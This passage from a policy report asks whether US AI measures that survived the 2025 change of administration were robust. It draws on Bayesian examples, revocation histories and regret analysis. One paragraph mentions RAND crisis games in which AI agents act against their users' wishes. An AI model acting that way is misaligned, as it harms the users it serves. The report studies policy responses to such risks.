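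Each comparison was right about a different part of what followed. Most of the tools lasted, but most of the rights protections did not, and the DNA screening rules came out late. Hedger's account of the break has proved the least accurate. He praised a plan under which the government would help companies where it could and "otherwise, get out of the way". Less than eleven months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

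## How much survival proves

If two administrations with opposed views both wanted a measure, its value probably does not depend on either one's view of AI. This is the reasoning behind treating the survivors as robust, and it has three premises:

- The two administrations judged AI policy by opposed standards.
- Each of them judged the measures afresh.
- A measure that passes both judgements is more likely to be worth having.

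Each premise holds for only some of the 40 measures, so survival is fairly good evidence for a few of them, such as DNA screening, and very weak evidence for many of the rest.

The word "robust" can also make the argument look better than it is. If it only means "likely to outlast a change of government", a measure that has outlasted one is robust almost by definition. Showing that the surviving measures are worth having requires separate evidence.

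### Whether the standards were opposed

The two administrations sounded opposed. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety. Stanford HAI contrasted Biden's emphasis on safeguards with the Action Plan's reliance on markets. But *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale that quotes Vance's speech, suggested there might be more continuity than some people expected.

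The standards overlapped most on China and American leadership. Just after Trump revoked EO 14110, Cameron Kerry of Brookings told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the order broadly resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI. He also doubted that the new administration would want advanced models to reach China. The Diplomat (2025) counted the government's turn to industrial policy as another sign of continuity.

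Both administrations assumed that the United States should stay ahead in AI by building much more computing power at home. Their agreement on the data-centre programme does not test that assumption, because the programme would probably have survived even if the assumption were wrong.

A shared goal did not guarantee that a policy would survive, because people who agree on a goal can still reject each other's methods. Biden and Trump both wanted to stay ahead of China, but the diffusion rule did not survive. Janet Egan of CNAS (2025) called Trump's approach to AI leadership "markedly different" because he promoted exports of American AI instead of focusing mainly on restrictions.

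This reply helps with the surviving chip licences, but not with public computing or faster permits, where the administrations largely agreed on the method too. The premise best fits measures that went against the new officials' stated views. They kept model testing although they thought safety rules held companies back, and they kept impact assessments for civilian agencies while complaining about bureaucracy.

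### Whether each administration judged afresh

A policy can also survive because nobody gets round to ending it. In December 2024, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* suggested that Trump's promised repeal could be "more of a rebrand", and noted that agencies would have carried out much of the order before he took office. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the IAPP that finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies worked to replace it.

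Trump's revocations on 20 January 2025 were not the result of careful review either. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige 2026), a study of Trump's early directives, describes him rescinding 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda "in one fell swoop". He also issued 26 executive orders of his own that day and signed some directives on stage at a rally. Officials may never have reviewed the individual measures that fell with EO 14110. Shaw anticipated the same problem with NSM-25, since officials might find it easier to repeal the whole memorandum and replace provisions as needed than to choose which ones to keep.

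Statutes explain little of the survival, because Congress required only one of the 40 measures. Shared advice probably explains more, since career civil servants write much of the detail under every president, and companies and think tanks take the same proposals to both parties. Stanford HAI, for example, had long advocated a national computing resource for researchers before Trump's advisers endorsed it in the Action Plan. If two administrations take the same advice from the same institute, their agreement is little more evidence that a policy is good than a single opinion would be.

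The best evidence that officials judged a measure afresh is that they put work into it. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier executive orders, argues that revoking an order is a simple yes-or-no decision, while writing extensive new text takes more time and coordination between agencies. On that reasoning, the survival of a reworked measure is better evidence of a fresh judgement than the survival of an untouched one. The record fits this argument: every measure that officials had reworked by July 2025 lasted to December 2026, while several that they had left alone did not.

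But even a rewrite can involve little thought, because officials often start from the old text and copying a clause is easy. The nearly identical rules on waivers for civilian agencies might show that Trump's budget office approved of Biden's version, or only that it had no objection.

### Whether passing both judgements shows merit

A measure that both administrations examined carefully and approved might still be a weak one that nobody had a reason to remove. CAISI is cheap and cannot block a model's release, so it might last under almost any president, whether or not its tests prevented any harm.

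Other measures may last because they suit powerful people. An essay in Just Security argues this about the voluntary review of June 2026. Leading developers can help write the rules and present themselves as the government's trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up, and the White House gains influence over who gets the best models. Both could want the review even if it made nobody safer. Rostoum, in *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation*, thought the Action Plan as a whole had given large technology companies "nearly everything" they wanted.

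A good measure can also be dropped because of who wrote it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders in his first year back in office, and that experts disagreed over whether he was keeping campaign promises or acting on personal animosity. Either motive could end a useful policy, and the comparison of error rates across demographic groups is a plausible example. It is a basic check on whether software works, but it belonged to a set of rules that also promoted equity, which Trump had promised to remove.

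These objections are weaker for policies that survived despite some reason to drop them. Licences for chip sales to China cost American companies revenue, and the companies lobbied for wider sales, yet both presidents kept licensing. DNA screening had industry support, but Trump justified it differently from Biden and asked for tougher enforcement. It is harder to argue that either measure lasted only because it imposed little burden and did no harm.

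### An example with invented numbers

How much survival proves depends on how often weak measures survive too. Suppose an administration inherits 100 measures, 50 robust and 50 weak. Before we know whether a measure survived, the chance that it is robust (the prior) is 0.5. Suppose also that robust measures survive 80% of the time.

| | If half of weak measures survive | If a fifth of weak measures survive |
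|---|---|---|
| Robust measures that survive | 40 | 40 |
| Weak measures that survive | 25 | 10 |
| Chance that a survivor is robust | 40 ÷ 65 = 0.62 | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 |
| Robust measures that officials drop | 10 | 10 |
| Weak measures that officials drop | 25 | 40 |
| Chance that a dropped measure is robust | 10 ÷ 35 = 0.29 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20 |

Survival raises the chance that a measure is robust from 0.50 to 0.62 in the first case and to 0.80 in the second. Robust measures are equally likely to survive in both cases. The results differ only because officials weed out weak measures more strictly in the second.

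NSM-25 in July 2025 was probably closer to the first case, or worse. Trump's officials had not yet replaced it, and leaving it alone took no effort. If three quarters of weak measures would have survived neglect, the chance that a surviving measure is robust is 0.52. The DNA screening policy is probably closer to the second case, because officials decided to strengthen it and then wrote a new version.

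The same reasoning applies to measures that were removed. If officials would have dropped 90% of the measures in a revoked order regardless of quality, a measure's removal is no evidence of whether it is robust, and the chance that it is robust stays at 0.50. The duty to report on frontier models is roughly in this position, since it ended on Trump's first day along with everything else in EO 14110.

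The result also depends on how many measures were robust to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 were, then 16 robust measures and 16 weak ones would survive in the stricter case, and a survivor would have an even chance of being robust. People who already thought badly of Biden's programme can therefore reasonably remain doubtful about what is left of it.

### What a natural experiment needs

The 2025 change of administration resembles a natural experiment but falls short of one, because it meets each of the three required conditions only partly or not at all.

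One condition is that a policy's merit must not influence whether it is exposed to the change. The election roughly meets this condition, because voters did not choose a president according to the quality of Biden's AI measures. The timing of the measures is a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that a departing president who expects a successor to disagree has a reason to issue orders late. Biden's officials published the diffusion rule, the rule for chip factories and the data-centre order in their last week, when they knew who would take over. They could have chosen the measures, or their wording, with Trump in mind.

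The change of administration also doesn't provide a comparison group, as an experiment would. It reached every federal measure at once, so nobody can know what would have happened to the same 40 measures under a second Democratic term. Some would probably have ended then too. A Democratic president would have faced the same protests from allies about the diffusion rule, for example. Comparing the measures that survived with those that ended helps a little, but the two groups differ in cost, purpose and legal form as well as in quality.

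The last condition is evidence from more than one handover. The table of measures has 40 rows but covers a single handover, and most of the later changes in grade came wholly or partly from one document, NSPM-11. More handovers would help greatly if later officials decided independently. In the invented example, a measure that survived two independent handovers would have a 0.72 chance of being robust if half of weak measures survive each handover, and a 0.94 chance if a fifth do.

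AI also changed during the period. A Democratic administration might well have responded to Mythos with a review of models before release, as Trump's did. If so, the new interest in oversight reflects what models could do by then, and differences between the Biden and Trump administrations don't explain it. A measure's return in 2026 may be good evidence that a danger had become obvious, but not that the measure was right in 2023.

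So neither date is ideal for judging the measures. By July 2025 the government had changed much more than the technology, but officials had not yet made many of their decisions. By December 2026 they had made more, but those decisions reflected new models as well as the officials' own principles.

Measures with an expiry date come closest to a fair test of support, because someone has to decide whether to continue them. NSF chose to turn the National AI Research Resource pilot into a permanent system instead of letting it lapse. That choice is better evidence of support than the survival of a directive that nobody had to renew.

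A record of which policies survived doesn't show whether they worked. To find that out, researchers would need evidence about harm, such as successful attacks or wrongly refused benefits, under different rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden science official, told the IAPP in January 2025 that the country was in "a live experiment", but he meant a test of whether companies would follow AI governance principles voluntarily.

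### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders outlast the president who signed them. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them, or 12%. The rate was about the same whether or not the presidency had changed parties. Pfiffner and Lee suggest this is because most orders are routine and administrative.

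*Between Two Fires* reports more change. Presidents altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked 31%. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, and Pfiffner and Lee left out orders that the same president signed and later reversed. On either count, orders commonly survive, so an order's survival is unremarkable.

Biden's orders were much less likely to survive. George W. Bush reversed 64 earlier orders in eight years, the most of any president in Pfiffner and Lee's count, while Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda in a day. As the example showed, surviving a hostile president is stronger evidence that a measure is good only if officials are harder on weak measures than on robust ones. If a president revokes good and bad orders alike, fewer survive, but their survival is no better evidence of their quality.

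*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results supported a theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on its own fixed characteristics and partly on the later political climate, which can change without the policy getting any better or worse.

*Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing or united Congress, or strong public disapproval, because they expect retaliation. Trump's own party controlled both houses of Congress in 2025, so fear of Congress is unlikely to explain why he left a Biden measure alone.

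A policy that survives one handover may still fall at the next. According to the Congressional Research Service, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in April 1992 to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Each time the White House changed parties, the new president reversed the policy: Bill Clinton in 1993, George W. Bush in 2001, and Barack Obama in 2009. Several of the AI measures on discrimination could follow the same pattern, so their absence in December 2026 may be temporary.

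These studies count orders, while this report grades individual measures. The studies would count EO 14110 as one revoked order, although agencies continued much of the work it began. The historical rates are a useful warning that survival is common, but they cannot serve as the percentages in the invented example.

### The 2021 transition

The only earlier handover to compare is that of January 2021, when Biden inherited two executive orders on AI that Trump had signed in his first term, EO 13859 in 2019 and EO 13960 in 2020. Biden revoked dozens of Trump's orders that year but kept these two.

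The contents help explain why. Shaw notes that Trump told NIST in the 2019 order to plan for technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. He told civilian agencies in the 2020 order to use AI that was safe, transparent and accountable. Shaw concludes that Biden "continued along a similar course". The 2021 transition is therefore evidence that such principles can outlast a change of party, but it also weakens the premise that Trump and Biden judged AI by opposed standards.

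The orders did much less well in practice. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022) examined both orders and the AI in Government Act almost two years into Biden's term. Its researchers searched more than 200 agencies for evidence of the main tasks:

- They could confirm from public evidence that officials had carried out fewer than 40% of all the requirements.
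- Of the agencies they examined, 88% had not produced a plan identifying their legal powers over AI.
- Roughly half or more had not filed an inventory of how they used AI.

The researchers blamed a lack of leadership and capacity. Some of the delay may date from Trump's time in office, and agencies may have done some of the work out of public view. Still, the policies had survived for almost two years while many agencies did not carry them out, even when the Act required them to.

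The inventories have survived two changes of administration, which no other measure in the comparison clearly has. Only the first tested whether an opponent would keep them, when Biden continued a policy that Trump had started. The second is weaker evidence, because Trump's officials in 2025 inherited their own president's policy and could not legally end it.

### Robust to politics and robust to how AI develops

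A measure can be worth having under both parties' values and still fail if AI develops in an unexpected way. Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty address this risk by looking for policies that work acceptably when people cannot agree on how likely different futures are or which model of the world is right.

One method is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of an action in a given state of the world as the benefit of the best available action minus the benefit of the action chosen. The decision maker has to work out each action's regret in every state, but doesn't need to know how probable each state is.

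In this invented example, a government chooses between three policies without knowing how quickly AI will become dangerous:

| Policy | Benefit if slowly | Benefit if quickly | Regret if slowly | Regret if quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Voluntary tests | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mandatory licensing | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Voluntary tests are the robust choice because they are never far from the best option. But if licensing were worth 20 instead of 8 when AI became dangerous quickly, the largest regret for voluntary tests would be 14. Licensing, whose largest regret would still be 6, would then be the robust choice. The survival of voluntary testing under two presidents is not enough to tell which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

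Climate researchers have applied the method on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economic model from the published literature, used them to produce candidate policies, and tested each policy on all of them. Preparing for the possibility of being wrong favoured faster emissions cuts. A robust policy therefore need not be mild, although mildness helps a policy survive a change of government. The handover also exposed Biden's measures to only two sets of political assumptions and one course of technological events.

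Some policies are easier to defend because the case for them depends little on predictions about the future. Hallegatte (2010) calls a climate adaptation strategy "no-regret" if it brings benefits even without climate change, as better building standards do. *Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on climate risks, adds "low-regret" options, which cost so little that it hardly matters if they prove unnecessary.

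Applied tentatively to AI, the two senses of robustness give four combinations:

| | Useful in most AI futures | Value depends on how AI develops |
|---|---|---|
| Survived to December 2026 | Hiring AI specialists | Licences for chip sales to China |
| Dropped by December 2026 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Reporting duty with a compute threshold |

Agencies would need good technologists even if AI stopped improving, so hiring them makes sense almost however AI develops. Chip licences matter less if Chinese factories catch up or if developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips. The nuclear rule imposes little burden whether AI improves slowly or quickly, although it has no known public replacement. The reporting duty was also a small burden, but its value depended on officials updating the threshold as training became more efficient.

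Officials can make a policy more robust by making it easy to change. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues recommend methods for weighing robustness against cost and comparing how flexibly different options respond to change. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes software that generates thousands of scenarios so that planners can look for AI policies that are both robust and adaptable. By this reasoning, a measure that officials recast may be more robust than one they kept word for word. A DNA screening rule, for example, would soon be out of date if it never changed.

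### Recommendations that recur across reports

Another possible sign of robustness is that analysts with different expectations about AI keep recommending preparation for more than one future. Several national-security publications on advanced AI did so in 2025 and 2026. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans and look for practical steps to take now, "whether one is bullish or bearish" about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends contingency plans for the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It also recommends that officials decide in advance which events would make them reconsider.

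Exercises can test such plans more directly. Girven describes 52 runs of crisis games at RAND, based on nine scenarios, including cyberattacks, economic disruption and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Policymakers, researchers and industry leaders played them for more than 1,400 player hours in a year. Unlike a change of president, these games could provide evidence that a capability is useful however AI develops, if players facing very different crises kept needing it.

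Recurrence among recommendations can identify good ideas that no government has adopted, which survival cannot. For example, none of the 40 measures is a general plan for a sudden advance in AI, so the change of administration could not test one. But an administration that keeps a measure has to fund and defend it, whereas someone who only recommends it does not.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence when the advice comes from a shared source. RAND researchers both wrote the 2025 article and ran the games, so the agreement between the two is not independent. Experts in the field also disagree on some points. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, aims to turn "polarized debates" about AGI into concrete strategies. Agreement between people who start with very different views would be stronger evidence than repetition among colleagues.

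Both tests give some support to measuring what models can do. Two administrations kept the government's testing office, and the contingency plans depend on someone noticing when AI reaches an important threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two such thresholds: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. CAISI's tests for hacking and biological risks would not necessarily detect either, and its published mission no longer lists tests of how American models behave when they act on their own.
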